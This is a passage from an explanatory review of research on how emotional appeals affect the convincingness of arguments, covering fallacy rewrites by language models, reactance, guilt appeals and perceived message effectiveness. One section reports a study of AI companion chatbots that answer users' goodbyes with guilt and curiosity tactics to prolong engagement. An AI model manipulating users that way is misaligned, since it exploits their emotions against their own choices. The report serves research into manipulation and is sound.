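Every change is in the intended direction, but toning down the Emo-DeFaBel arguments made almost no difference, probably because an explanation of how cells mutate has little emotion to remove. The negative result for this collection is therefore mainly about adding emotion to dry, factual arguments and is only weak evidence about removing it. Chen and Eger suggest that such topics call for factual evidence, so emotion has less influence or even does harm. This seems plausible, since an emotional appeal doesn't help answer a factual question such as whether sharks get cancer.

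These scores also describe only the majority of readers. A heightened speech may move three readers out of five, and the other two probably wouldn't change their rankings. Since readers answered both questions about every combination, researchers could check whether the people who changed their minds about convincingness were the ones who felt the difference in emotion, which would be a more direct test than the overall rates.

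### Why parliamentary debates may be different

Positive shifts lead negative ones by an average of 8 points in the parliamentary debates, but the lead may vary widely between debates. The consistency rate, the positivity rate and the rate of negative shifts must add up to 100 per cent. For the German debates, the first version of the paper gives a consistency rate of 60 per cent and a positivity rate of 20 per cent, which leaves about 20 per cent for negative shifts and no clear lead for positive ones. For the British debates on war and refugees, the figures are 56 and 25 per cent, which leaves 19 per cent for negative shifts and a lead of about 6 points. If these figures are right, the lead in the debates on bills must be around 18 points for the average to be 8.

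Those bills would ban exports of live animals for slaughter, ban the shark fin trade, punish pet theft, stop the advertising of cruel animal attractions abroad, and give leave to parents of newborns in hospital care. Few readers are likely to oppose any of these. Before the experiment, annotators labelled 234 argumentative passages from the debates and found that 170 supported the bill and only two opposed it. The clearest evidence that emotion helps may therefore come from moving speeches for causes that readers already favoured. We don't know whether emotion would also make a speech against parental leave more convincing.

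Readers' personalities may also matter. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) studied belief change in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* and found that emotional arguments were more convincing to conscientious, open and agreeable people. An average effect near zero could therefore result from gains among some readers and losses among others.

There is also some evidence that people dislike displays of emotion. Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* reports on six experiments with 6,400 participants, who judged expressions of fear or sadness less authentic and appropriate than neutral ones. But these results don't fully support the headline, because someone can find a tearful post about climate change inappropriate and still accept its argument. The experiments also concern the emotion a person expresses rather than the emotion the audience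 feels.

### Making bad arguments more moving

Chen and colleagues, who had language models make fallacious arguments more emotional, started with 200 short examples used to teach logic, 40 for each of five fallacies:

- generalising from too few cases;
- attacking a person instead of answering them;
- appealing to what most people believe or do;
- mistaking a coincidence or correlation for a cause;
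- assuming the conclusion in the premises.

The models rewrote each argument four times, using two of three methods. With imagery, the model added a sentence that evokes a mental image. For example, it added a line about imagining the joy of watching a ferret dart around the room to an argument that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. With storytelling, the model added a personal anecdote. With loaded words, it replaced neutral words with stronger ones. The researchers dropped another method, vivid description, because it often disrupted the original reasoning.

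Three readers judged each of the 1,000 original and rewritten arguments. They named their strongest emotion, identified the fallacy or chose "none", and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5. All the readers were native English speakers from Britain or the United States who had completed higher education. In a quiz beforehand, they identified an average of 3.81 out of five simple fallacies.

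Readers' F1 score for naming fallacies, which falls when they miss or misname one, was 0.563 for the original arguments and about 0.48 for the emotional rewrites, a relative drop of 14.5 per cent. Readers still labelled about 86 per cent of the rewrites as fallacious, compared with about 91 per cent of the originals, so the emotional versions mainly made it harder to say which fallacy an argument contained.

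However, every argument in the experiment was fallacious. Without sound arguments for comparison, we can't tell whether emotion made readers worse at distinguishing good reasoning from bad or just less inclined to find fault.

On average, readers rated the rewritten arguments only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. For a reader whose ratings have a standard deviation of one point, that is 0.04 points on the five-point scale.

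Missed fallacies could account for nearly all of this increase. Readers rated arguments in which they saw no fallacy about 0.9 standard deviations above average. Most arguments in which they did see one scored close to average or slightly below. If rewriting led readers to miss the fallacy in an extra 5 arguments out of 100, and each gained 0.9, the overall average would rise by 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.045. This calculation is rough, and finding an argument convincing might instead cause readers to miss the fallacy, since they have less reason to look for a flaw.

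### The lowest rating and the longer text

Most of these arguments convinced few readers. Readers gave the lowest possible rating 59.1 per cent of the time, and the average rating was 1.67. This floor effect makes the small increase hard to interpret.

A rise of 0.04 standard deviations could appear even if emotion did no good on balance, because ratings can't go below 1. For example, four readers might all rate the original argument at 1, and an emotional rewrite might make it one point more convincing to two of them and one point less convincing to the other two. The first two would now rate it at 2, but the other two would have to stay at 1. The average would rise from 1 to 1.5, although the gains and losses were equal.

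The floor of the scale can also hide real gains. If a rewrite turns an absurd argument into a very bad one, a reader may rate both at 1. So the experiment can't show that emotion has little effect on arguments that people take seriously. Showing that would require arguments that start near the middle of the scale.

The rewriting methods also differ in how much text they add. The lengths below come from an earlier test of eight models, and the other figures come from the main experiment.

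| Method | Words added | Change in convincingness (standard deviations) | F1 for naming fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | 19.8 | +0.04 | 0.505 |
| Loaded words | 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.473 |
| Storytelling | 24.5 | +0.13 | 0.468 |

Storytelling made arguments slightly more convincing, and loaded words made them slightly less so. In the earlier test, people rated the emotional appeal of the three kinds of rewriting almost equally, though the raters didn't agree very well. If stronger emotion made these arguments more convincing, the three kinds of rewriting should have had similar effects.

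A more likely explanation is that a story can also contain new evidence. The rewritten version of one argument for ghosts describes a trip to a reportedly haunted hotel, where the speaker and some friends "captured some compelling evidence". This is weak evidence, but the original had less. Changing "don't like K-pop" to "hate K-pop" adds no evidence. To separate the effect of emotion from that of extra content, researchers could add an equally long but unemotional story to some of the arguments, such as a dull account of the same trip.

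Chen and colleagues found that performance in detecting fallacies tended to drop less when more words were added to an argument, with a correlation of 0.619 between added length and improvement. The effect is therefore not straightforwardly explained by flaws being harder to find in longer texts. They suggest that imagery and storytelling typically leave the original argument intact, whereas loaded words change the argument itself.

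That correlation comes from grouping the texts by added length, in steps of five words up to 40. This gives only about eight groups, so a correlation of 0.619 could easily arise by chance. Storytelling also doesn't fit the tendency, because it added the most words and had the lowest average F1.

### The emotions readers reported

The differences were larger when Chen and colleagues compared readers by which emotion they felt. Readers who reported fear, sadness or enjoyment rated arguments about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Those who felt no emotion gave ratings close to average (0.027), and those who felt anger or disgust gave significantly lower ratings than that.

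These differences are several times as large as the effect of rewriting, but the two results are compatible, because emotion may have a moderate effect on only the few readers who feel it. The many answers of "none" show that models often failed to evoke an emotion. If fear itself raises convincingness by 0.3 standard deviations, and rewriting frightened one additional reader in eight, average convincingness would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations.

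Alternatively, as in ContArgA, the emotion may come from being convinced, since a reader who spots the flaw in a frightening argument has little reason to be afraid. Frightened readers were also worse at naming fallacies than readers who felt nothing (F1 of 0.283 versus 0.437), perhaps because missing the fallacy was what left them frightened.

Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that readers' emotions affect how convincing they find an argument, rather than the reverse. Readers who felt enjoyment were the best at identifying fallacies (0.528), yet they found the arguments more convincing than most readers did. The researchers suggest that enjoyment makes people more open to a claim without stopping them from examining it, while fear and sadness make arguments convincing by impairing people's reasoning. They note that some earlier studies found that pleasant feelings improve critical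 thinking, while others found that unpleasant feelings do.

Testing the idea of two routes would require assigning emotions at random. For example, researchers could randomly choose who watches a frightening, an enjoyable or a neutral film clip before giving everyone the same arguments. If the frightened group missed more fallacies, missing them could not have caused the fear. This test would not show whether fear caused by the argument itself has the same effect as fear left over from a film.

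Other evidence suggests that it matters whether an emotion is pleasant. In an experiment with 395 students, arguments that appealed to positive emotions seemed stronger to readers than both neutral arguments and appeals to negative emotions. The negative appeals had no advantage over the neutral arguments, which suggests that strong feeling alone is not enough. But an argument that promises something good usually differs in content from one that warns of something bad, so the pleasant feeling may not fully explain the result. Students who were personally involved in the issue also found the arguments stronger.

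### Is arousal what persuades?

None of these experiments deliberately varied arousal. A simple version of the arousal claim is that an argument becomes more convincing when it arouses any strong, activating emotion in readers. If so, anger, fear and joy should make an argument more convincing, and calm states such as relief and sadness should help less or not at all.

The table compares this prediction with the correlations from ContArgA and the emotions that readers reported in the fallacy experiment. The arousal column shows only the level typical of each emotion.

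| Emotion | Typical arousal | Correlation with convincingness in ContArgA | Readers who felt it in the fallacy experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy or enjoyment | High | 0.45 | More convinced |
| Fear | High | 0.01 | More convinced |
| Anger | High | −0.22 | Less convinced |
| Relief | Low | 0.51 | Not an option |
| Sadness | Low | −0.13 | More convinced |
| Boredom | Low | −0.49 | Not an option |

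The results mostly don't support the prediction that more activating emotions make an argument more convincing. Anger is highly activating but goes with lower convincingness in both studies. Relief is calm but has the highest correlation with convincingness in the table. Boredom fits the prediction best, since bored readers are both calm and unconvinced, but they may well be bored because the argument is poor.

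The two studies agree about joy and anger but disagree about fear and sadness, possibly because their arguments differ in quality. When most arguments are too weak to take seriously, any fear or sadness may be a sign that the reader accepted the claim. ContArgA's arguments are about real controversies, and a reader can be saddened by a serious proposal while rejecting it.

A subtler version of the claim is that arousal strengthens whatever reaction a reader already has, so that readers who like an argument like it more and readers who dislike it dislike it more. The invented average ratings of convincingness below show what an experiment might find if this were true.

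| | Calm readers | Activated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feeling | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Unpleasant feeling | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Arousal raises convincingness by 0.5 in the first row and lowers it by 0.5 in the second, so its average effect is zero. The average hides the fact that arousal triples the difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings, from 0.5 to 1.5. The existing correlations don't particularly favour this version either, since the strongest are for relief and boredom, the calmest emotions in the table. But these are names of emotions, not measurements of arousal, and a reader who feels relief may still be highly aroused.

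A proper test would need to vary arousal and valence separately. One could write four versions of an argument with the same evidence, each meant to evoke a different emotion: contentment, excitement, gloom or anger. This is hard to do well because the facts that make people angry are rarely the ones that make them gloomy. For instance, an accusation against bottle companies gives readers someone to blame, while a description of a starving seabird may not.

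Another approach is to raise readers' heart rates before they read the argument. Half of the participants could ride an exercise bike for a few minutes while the others sit still. Everyone would then read the same texts, so differences in content could not affect the result. But people who know that the bike made their hearts race may discount the feeling, as people seem to have done in the experiment on sorrow. Exercise could also tire or distract them. Even if the bike made no difference, excitement caused by an argument itself might still make that argument more convincing.

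We would not conclude from this evidence that arousal generally makes arguments convincing. Whether an emotion makes an argument more or less convincing seems to depend less on how arousing the emotion is than on which emotion it is and what readers already think of the argument.

### Attention, sharing and belief

The claim that arousal makes an argument more convincing may seem more plausible than it should because persuasion outside the laboratory has several stages. People have to notice an argument and read it before it can convince them, and they may then pass it on to others. Arousal could help at one stage and have no effect or do harm at another.

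Suppose 1,000 people scroll past a calm post about bottled water, and another 1,000 scroll past an alarming one.

| Post | People who read it | Share of readers convinced | People convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Alarming | 300 | 8% | 24 |

The alarming post convinces more than twice as many people, although its readers find it slightly less convincing on average. A campaigner might reasonably prefer it but wrongly conclude that alarm makes the argument itself more convincing. The two posts may also have different kinds of readers. The alarming one might attract people who worry about their health, and the calm one mostly people interested in water quality.

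Neither rewriting experiment measures this advantage, because the researchers recruited people to judge every text they received. That design is right for studying convincingness, but it means that the experiments' small or mixed effects are no reason to think emotional posts have little influence online, where nobody has to read to the end.

Emotion can also draw readers to a post and then distract them from its reasoning. Anna may read the bottled-water post because of the word "cancer" and then think about her father instead of asking what the evidence is. Asking readers afterwards what evidence the post gave would help to detect this, since a rating of convincingness alone wouldn't show whether they had taken in the argument.

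Share counts can't replace ratings either. Ben may send the alarming post to ten friends because he agrees with it, wants them to laugh at it, or is furious that anyone would frighten people like that. The platform would record ten shares in each case.

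## When readers take an emotional appeal for manipulation

A reader who forwards an alarming post about bottled water because he is furious that anyone would frighten people like that is angry at the speaker, not about the issue. Theories of persuasion predict that anger at the speaker makes an argument less convincing. Together, they suggest a chain of reactions. Suppose a charity that digs wells sends Ben a letter asking him to give up bottled water and donate the money he saves. The letter adds, "While you sip from your bottle, a child is drinking from a ditch."

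1. Ben notices that the sentence about the child is there to make him feel guilty.
2. He infers that the charity cares more about his money than about giving him reasons.
3. He feels pressured, because refusing now seems heartless.
4. He argues back in his head. His bottle didn't dirty the ditch, and the letter doesn't mention what a well costs.
5. He finds the argument less convincing than he would have without that sentence.

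Any step in this chain may fail to lead to the next. Ben may notice the tactic and think it fair, since charities openly ask for money, or he may resent the pressure and still conclude that the charity is right. If this happens often, felt manipulation and convincingness should correlate only weakly, as they do in ContArgA (−0.10).

### Recognising a tactic

The first two steps come from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), which objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In this model, shoppers have intuitive theories about how selling works and use them to pursue their own goals. Ben uses his knowledge of persuaders' tactics in step 1 and of their goals in step 2.

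Friestad and Wright call people's use of this knowledge "coping", which needn't mean resisting. Ben could recognise the appeal to guilt but decide that the charity is honest about its aims and think more highly of it. However, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, reports that persuasion knowledge mostly leads people to cope more actively and to evaluate marketers' actions less favourably. The findings vary considerably.

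Some of the more direct evidence comes from labels telling people that a company paid for what they are reading. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on these labels. The labels increased persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered people's opinions of the brand, the source and the content's credibility.

But readers who see a label don't have to notice the persuasive aim themselves. The label also reveals that what looked like an ordinary article was an advertisement, which is itself a reason for distrust. A speaker who argues against plastic bottles at a town-hall meeting is openly trying to persuade, so working out the speaker's aim may matter much less there.

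### Feeling pushed

The third and fourth steps come from Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance. The more a threatened freedom matters to people, the more motivated they are to restore it. Researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. They try to provoke it in some participants with forceful wording, such as "you must", and give others a suggestion, such as "consider".

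*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies of this kind and reports these average correlations.

| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | 0.21 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | 0.17 |
| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 |

Every link has the expected sign, but the links are weak, so their combined effect is very weak. We can estimate it by multiplying the correlations along each route. The route through anger gives 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05, and the route through negative thoughts gives 0.17 × −0.18, or about −0.03. Even if the two routes were entirely separate and we could add them, forceful wording would have a correlation of only −0.08 with persuasion through reactance, which would explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in persuasion.

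This estimate also assumes that every link is causal. That is reasonable for the first two links, because the researchers decided who read the forceful wording. It is less secure for the link between anger and persuasion, because the researchers did not control who became angry. A smoker who has no wish to quit may be angry and unpersuaded whatever the wording, so prior views probably explain part of that correlation.

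In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. They included a step between the message and people's reaction to it, the feeling that the message threatens their freedom. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that this feeling was strongly associated with reactance, but that reactance was only weakly linked to persuasion. The number of forceful features in a message, such as "must" or an exclamation point, did not predict how strongly people reacted, so counting these features is a poor substitute for asking readers whether they feel pressured.

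These studies are mostly about orders, but an emotional appeal need not contain one. *Message effects on psychological reactance* pools six studies that compared emphasising what people would lose with emphasising what they would gain. The choice made almost no difference to anger or negative thoughts, so a warning does not seem to threaten people's freedom just because it is about a loss. Guilt appeals are a better test of the whole chain, because they evoke an emotion and also make refusing awkward.

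### Guilt and the anger that comes with it

Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* describes a television advertisement by the drug company Merck. A woman with cervical cancer appears as the child she once was and asks whether her parents knew about the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cases. Monique Turner, who studies communication, expected the advertisement to work and approved of it, but Merck faced heavy criticism. The advertisement may still have worked, since the people who complained may not have been the parents who got their children vaccinated, or some people may have done both.

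*Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication*, a 2021 meta-analysis, found that more intense guilt appeals made people feel guiltier, with an average correlation of 0.29 across 24 results. They also made people angrier, with an average correlation of 0.24 across eight results. A researcher who measured only guilt would miss this side effect, which was almost as large as the intended one.

A 2015 experiment cited in *New Directions in Reactance Research* comes closest to following the whole chain. The researchers gave 240 American high-school students messages about taking school seriously that used low, moderate or high levels of guilt. Guilt led to negative thoughts because students noticed that the message was using it to persuade them, much as in Ben's case. But it led to anger directly, so students could get angry without first identifying the tactic. The guiltier they felt, the less favourable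 their attitudes to taking school seriously.

*Guilt Appeals in Advertising* (Coulter and Pinto, 1995) tested weak, moderate and strong guilt appeals on sixty working mothers. Moderate appeals evoked the most guilt, but the mothers' attitudes, and their views of the companies behind the advertisements, became less favourable as the appeals grew stronger. Anger accounted for much of this connection.

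A later experiment suggests that the sponsor matters. In *The effects of guilt-appeal intensity on persuasive and emotional outcomes* (2017), moderate appeals from commercial sponsors led to better attitudes to the brand than intense appeals, but intensity had a different effect for non-profit sponsors. That fits the second step of the chain, since a company has an obvious reason to make people feel guilty. The Advertising Research Foundation similarly advises agencies to avoid intense guilt in advertisements that link a product to a good cause.

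For moderate appeals to be the most persuasive, they must outperform weak appeals as well as intense ones. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* tested for this pattern across studies and found neither a straight-line nor a curved relationship between the amount of guilt that appeals evoked and their effect on attitudes and intentions. This test could miss a real peak, because the studies differ in many other ways and an appeal that counts as moderate in one may be strong in another. Still, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that moderate guilt persuades best.

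It also doesn't show that guilt appeals usually backfire. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 studies with 7,512 participants and found a small positive effect of 0.19 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who has read a guilt appeal would score higher than one who hasn't about 55 per cent of the time. Even this may overstate how well guilt appeals persuade, because guilt itself was one of the seven outcomes averaged, so an appeal that made people feel guilty and changed nothing else would still have contributed to the effect.

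Guilt appeals worked less well in these studies when they held people directly responsible for a problem than when they appealed to a general wish to improve society. Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility* suggests that people may see direct blame as overly manipulative. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Ben may reject the charity's letter simply because he thinks his bottle has nothing to do with the ditch.

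Guilt itself seems to make people more willing to do what someone asks. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combines 47 results and estimates the correlation between experienced guilt and compliance at 0.26. But people can comply without forming a favourable attitude. A reader may send a charity ten pounds to get rid of the guilt and think less of its argument than before.

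### Which appeals readers consider justified

If a guilt appeal annoys people mainly when they think they don't deserve the blame, it matters how they decide whether an appeal is fair. In their 2026 study of justified appeals, Chen and Eger collected judgements of 1,176 pairs of an emotional argument and a context describing the situation. The material came from British parliamentary debates about war and refugees and from claims about everyday topics, such as unsustainable logging, with evidence from Wikipedia. Language models wrote half the arguments and altered half the contexts, for example by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet.

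Five annotators judged each pair, and Chen and Eger kept the answers of the three who agreed most with the others. The annotators rated the appeal on four criteria and then rated how justified it was overall. The coefficients below show how strongly each criterion was associated with the overall rating, holding the other three constant.

| Criterion | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| The appeal is acceptable under social and cultural norms | 0.399 |
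| Its strength is proportionate to the evidence | 0.301 |
| The type of emotion fits the situation | 0.165 |
| The context logically supports the argument | 0.097 |

Logic may matter more than its small coefficient suggests, because most contexts supported the argument to some degree and logical support therefore varied little. People gave lower ratings to appeals in contexts that were neutral or opposed the argument, but on average still placed them between slightly and partly justified.

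Acceptability may matter less than its coefficient suggests, because asking whether an appeal is acceptable is close to asking whether it is justified. All the criteria were positively correlated with one another (0.52 to 0.73), so annotators may have formed one general impression of each appeal and used it to answer every question.

The pattern was different for guilt, where proportion to the evidence had by far the largest coefficient (0.502) and the coefficient for acceptability was close to zero (0.004). Chen and Eger suggest that people accept a guilt appeal mainly when there is enough evidence to assign blame. This would explain why blaming people directly tends to work badly, since a short advertisement rarely has room to prove that the viewer did anything wrong.

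Chen and Eger's results are good evidence that readers don't generally rate an emotional appeal as less justified just because it is strong. They compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context but differed in emotional strength. Comparing strong and weak appeals across the whole dataset would have been misleading, because a terrible situation can justify both a stronger appeal and a higher rating. The stronger appeal got the lower justification rating in only 20.7 per cent of the pairs. In the rest it got a higher rating or the same one, and ties are likely to be common on a five-point scale, so the result doesn't show that people prefer strong appeals.

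Annotators penalised weak evidence. When they marked an appeal down as disproportionate, they could give reasons, such as the harm being too small or too far in the future. Apart from cases where the context contradicted the argument, ratings were lowest when the source was unreliable.

Readers may feel manipulated when an appeal is out of proportion to the evidence. This is an inference, because Chen and Eger did not ask anyone whether they felt manipulated. The trickery account of manipulation, under which an appeal is manipulative if the emotion does not suit the situation, gives it some support. But a person can judge an appeal justified and still feel pushed, as the second parent in the lead example might even if she accepted everything the inspector said.

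The annotators also had an advantage over ordinary readers because they could see the context. Someone who reads the bottled-water argument online usually sees the word "cancer" without the evidence for or against it, and has to guess whether the fear is proportionate. But the annotators took the context as given, so if it included a study the speaker had invented linking bottled water to cancer, a strong appeal to fear would look proportionate to them. To test the inference, researchers could ask the same people whether an appeal is justified and whether they feel manipulated by it, showing the context to only half of them.

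### Tears on a screen

Readers may also be suspicious because they doubt that the speaker feels anything. *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026) describes in full the six climate-change experiments behind the Neuroscience News report on stoic arguments.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 865 | Whether a teacher in a news article is calm, sad or afraid |
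| 2 | 1,200 | Whether a mother in a television transcript is for or against lessons on climate change, and whether the issue makes her cry |
| 3 | 1,000 | Whether a journalist includes a calm, sad or fearful quotation |
| 4 | 1,171 | Whether the same sad words are in a text message, a comment, a post on X or a news article |
| 5 | 1,001 | Whether sad words are on X without a face, or on TikTok with a neutral or a sad face |
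| 6 | 1,160 | Whether calm words on TikTok come with no face, a neutral face or a sad face |

Only the last two experiments compare more and less emotional posts on social media, and the difference between those posts is in the face. The fourth experiment has no calm version. The main questions were whether the person's response was appropriate and whether she seemed sincere, trustworthy and truly sad, so the experiments mostly measured what people thought of the speaker rather than whether she persuaded them.

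The second experiment came closer to measuring persuasion. When the mother cried, people on her side of the climate issue rated her response 0.095 less appropriate on a scale from 0 to 1, and people on the other side rated it 0.060 less appropriate. Being on her side had a much larger effect on the rating, 0.28. Her tears had no significant effect on people's willingness to act on climate change, such as by signing a petition. Neuroscience News itself quotes Andrews as saying that participants were no less worried about climate change after seeing someone get emotional about it.

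In the fifth and sixth experiments, a sad face made the woman seem less sincere than a neutral one did, by 0.11 and 0.07 respectively. But it did not make people more likely to think that her goal was to persuade, which doesn't fit the chain very well. In the sixth, adding either face to the post slightly increased the impression that she was trying to persuade, by 0.05 for the neutral face and 0.04 for the sad one.

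Participants may have suspected a motive other than persuasion, which a question about persuasion wouldn't measure. Several wrote that people post such things for attention or "clout", and one called the woman "very insincere and manipulative". Andrews told the Cornell Chronicle, in an interview that Neuroscience News reprinted in part, that people tended to see the emotion as manipulative. The evidence for this comes from comments like the one about the woman, since none of the main rating questions mentioned manipulation.

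Someone who says publicly that she is sad may not be appealing to anyone's emotions. The woman with the sad face in the sixth experiment only recommended a report on climate change. People's distrust of tearful posts may not extend to an argument meant to make readers sad, because such an argument gives them less reason to ask whether the speaker is really in tears.

### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

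Companies market AI companions as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in six popular apps, exchange four pairs of messages and then say it was leaving. In 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, the reply used one of six emotional tactics. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something the user would miss.

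The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as writing more messages, by up to fourteen times. Curiosity and anger caused the increase, not enjoyment. In a final experiment, the same tactics made the chatbot seem more manipulative. They also made people more inclined to stop using the app, criticise it to others and think that the company could be legally liable. These negative effects were strongest when the language was coercive or needy.

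These replies, such as "You're leaving already?", give no reason for any conclusion, so nobody could rate how convincing they are as arguments, and the study can't show whether feeling manipulated makes an argument less convincing. It does suggest that people can resent a tactic and still do what it was meant to get them to do, at least for a few minutes. But De Freitas and colleagues measured continued chatting and the damage to the company in different experiments, so we can't tell whether the people who stayed longest were also the ones who would have felt most manipulated.

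Anger also has a different effect here than in the chain that began with Ben's letter, where it makes the reader resist and so be less convinced. A user who is angry with a chatbot may resist by sending another message to tell it to stop, which the researchers would count as engagement.

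## Whether the ratings predict a change of belief

Researchers have to ask people what they believe to find out whether an argument has changed their minds, because someone can send a chatbot ten angry messages without changing their beliefs. They usually ask people to rate a statement, such as "Bottled water is bad for your health", from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). If Ben answers 30 before reading an argument and 42 afterwards, his belief has changed by 12 points.

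### Measuring the change

Ben's answer might have risen even without the argument. The first question may have made him think about the issue, or he may have put the slider in a slightly different place. People whose first answer is unusually low, partly by chance, also tend to answer higher the next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

A control group shows how much of the change would have happened without the argument. Its members answer the same question twice but read something unrelated in between. If people who read the argument move by 12 points on average and the control group moves by 4, the argument accounts for 8 points.

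Researchers have to assign people to groups at random. If people chose their own reading, the bottled-water argument might attract those whose worries were already growing. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including ones that nobody measured.

With random assignment, researchers could skip the first question and compare only the final answers. Readers then couldn't repeat an earlier answer just to be consistent, but the study would need many more of them. It would need about 390 readers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Asking the first question and adjusting for the answers would reduce that number to about 140 if answers before and after reading correlate at 0.8.

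A change of belief that researchers measure after five minutes may be gone in a week, so they need to ask again later. A 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which Shen and colleagues cite, found that conversations with a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect lasted. But some participants drop out before the follow-up, and if the readers whom an argument annoyed are the most likely to drop out, the argument will look more persuasive than it was.

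### An argument that pleases people who already agree

Suppose a town is evenly split over a ban on plastic bottles, and researchers test two arguments for it. One accuses the bottle companies of laughing at the public, and the other explains what the town pays to clear up bottles. Readers rate how convincing each argument is from 1 to 5. The researchers also measure how much each argument raises support for the ban on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

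| Readers | Accusation: rating | Accusation: change | Costs: rating | Costs: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Opponents | 2 | 0 | 3 | +10 |
| Average | 3.5 | 0 | 3 | +5 |

Supporters rate the accusation highly, but they were already close to the top of the scale. Opponents find it insulting. The argument about costs excites neither group, yet it moves opponents by 10 points. Choosing the argument with the higher average rating would mean choosing the accusation, which changed no one's mind.

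Ratings from opponents alone would have favoured the right argument (3 against 2), so it matters who does the rating. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers judge AI-written replies to toxic Reddit posts. The workers rated some replies that drew on the conversation and the poster's earlier messages as more persuasive than generic ones. But the paper also describes a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which tailored replies could make toxicity worse, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. The two studies used different replies, so their results don't contradict each other, but a bystander's opinion of a reply is a poor substitute for the poster's reaction to it.

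### Perceived message effectiveness

People who plan health campaigns often have several draft advertisements and can't afford to test how each affects behaviour, so they ask members of the audience how convincing, powerful or effective the drafts are. Researchers call these ratings perceived message effectiveness, and a rating of convincingness is one version of it.

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and people's attitudes, equivalent to about 17 per cent of the variation in attitudes. They corrected the correlation for attenuation, so it estimates what perfectly reliable measures would show. They concluded that the ratings are valuable for planning campaigns, but left open which of the two causes the other.

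In a 2018 review, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested whether ratings can identify the more persuasive of two messages, which is how campaigners use them. In 151 comparisons, the message that people rated as more persuasive had in fact persuaded more only 58 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rank in the ratings and their rank in actual persuasion was −0.05.

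The ratings could still be useful despite the 58 per cent figure. With 151 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 66 per cent. A method that is right two times out of three would be worth using if it were cheap, but it wouldn't be reliable enough for a single important choice.

### Comparing people and comparing messages

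A correlation of 0.41 and a success rate close to chance can both be correct because they measure different things. The example below uses two invented arguments against bottled water, each with four readers. The first number in each pair is a reader's convincingness rating, and the second is the change in that reader's belief.

| Argument | Readers | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
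| Cancer | 2 and 0, 3 and 4, 4 and 8, 5 and 12 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Litter | 1 and 2, 2 and 6, 3 and 10, 4 and 14 | 2.5 | 8 |

Across all eight readers, the correlation between rating and belief change is 0.80, so readers who give higher ratings tend to change their minds more. Yet the cancer argument has a higher average rating than the litter argument and changes beliefs less. The correlation can't show this because it isn't calculated from the arguments' averages. At any given rating, the litter argument changes beliefs by 6 points more, perhaps because it contains a fact that readers hadn't heard.

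To learn whether ratings correctly rank arguments by how much they change beliefs, researchers need to average the ratings and the belief changes for each of many arguments, then correlate the two sets of averages. ContArgA records the necessary stances, but it has five readers per argument, so its averages are very uncertain.

The correlation across people may not reflect persuasion, because people may give higher ratings to messages they already agree with. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting might see an anti-smoking advertisement, think it makes an excellent point, and quit on the planned date. A committed smoker might think the same advertisement is stupid and carry on smoking. Their ratings would predict their behaviour even though the advertisement had no effect on either of them. Consistent with this, non-smokers tend to rate anti-smoking messages as more effective than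 smokers do, and people who have had the HPV vaccine give better ratings to messages that promote it.

### Replies from defenders of ratings

In a 2018 reply to O'Keefe, Davis and Duke argued that the success of real public-health campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. But a successful campaign doesn't show that the rejected drafts would have done worse.

A better reply is that many studies ask the wrong questions. Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, distinguish between ratings of a message ("This message is convincing") and ratings of its effect on oneself ("This message discourages me from wanting to smoke"). Among 703 American smokers who had carried messages on their cigarette packs for three weeks, ratings of personal effect were associated with quitting behaviours, such as stubbing out a cigarette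 early, even after controlling for ratings of the message (standardised coefficients of 0.36 to 0.66).

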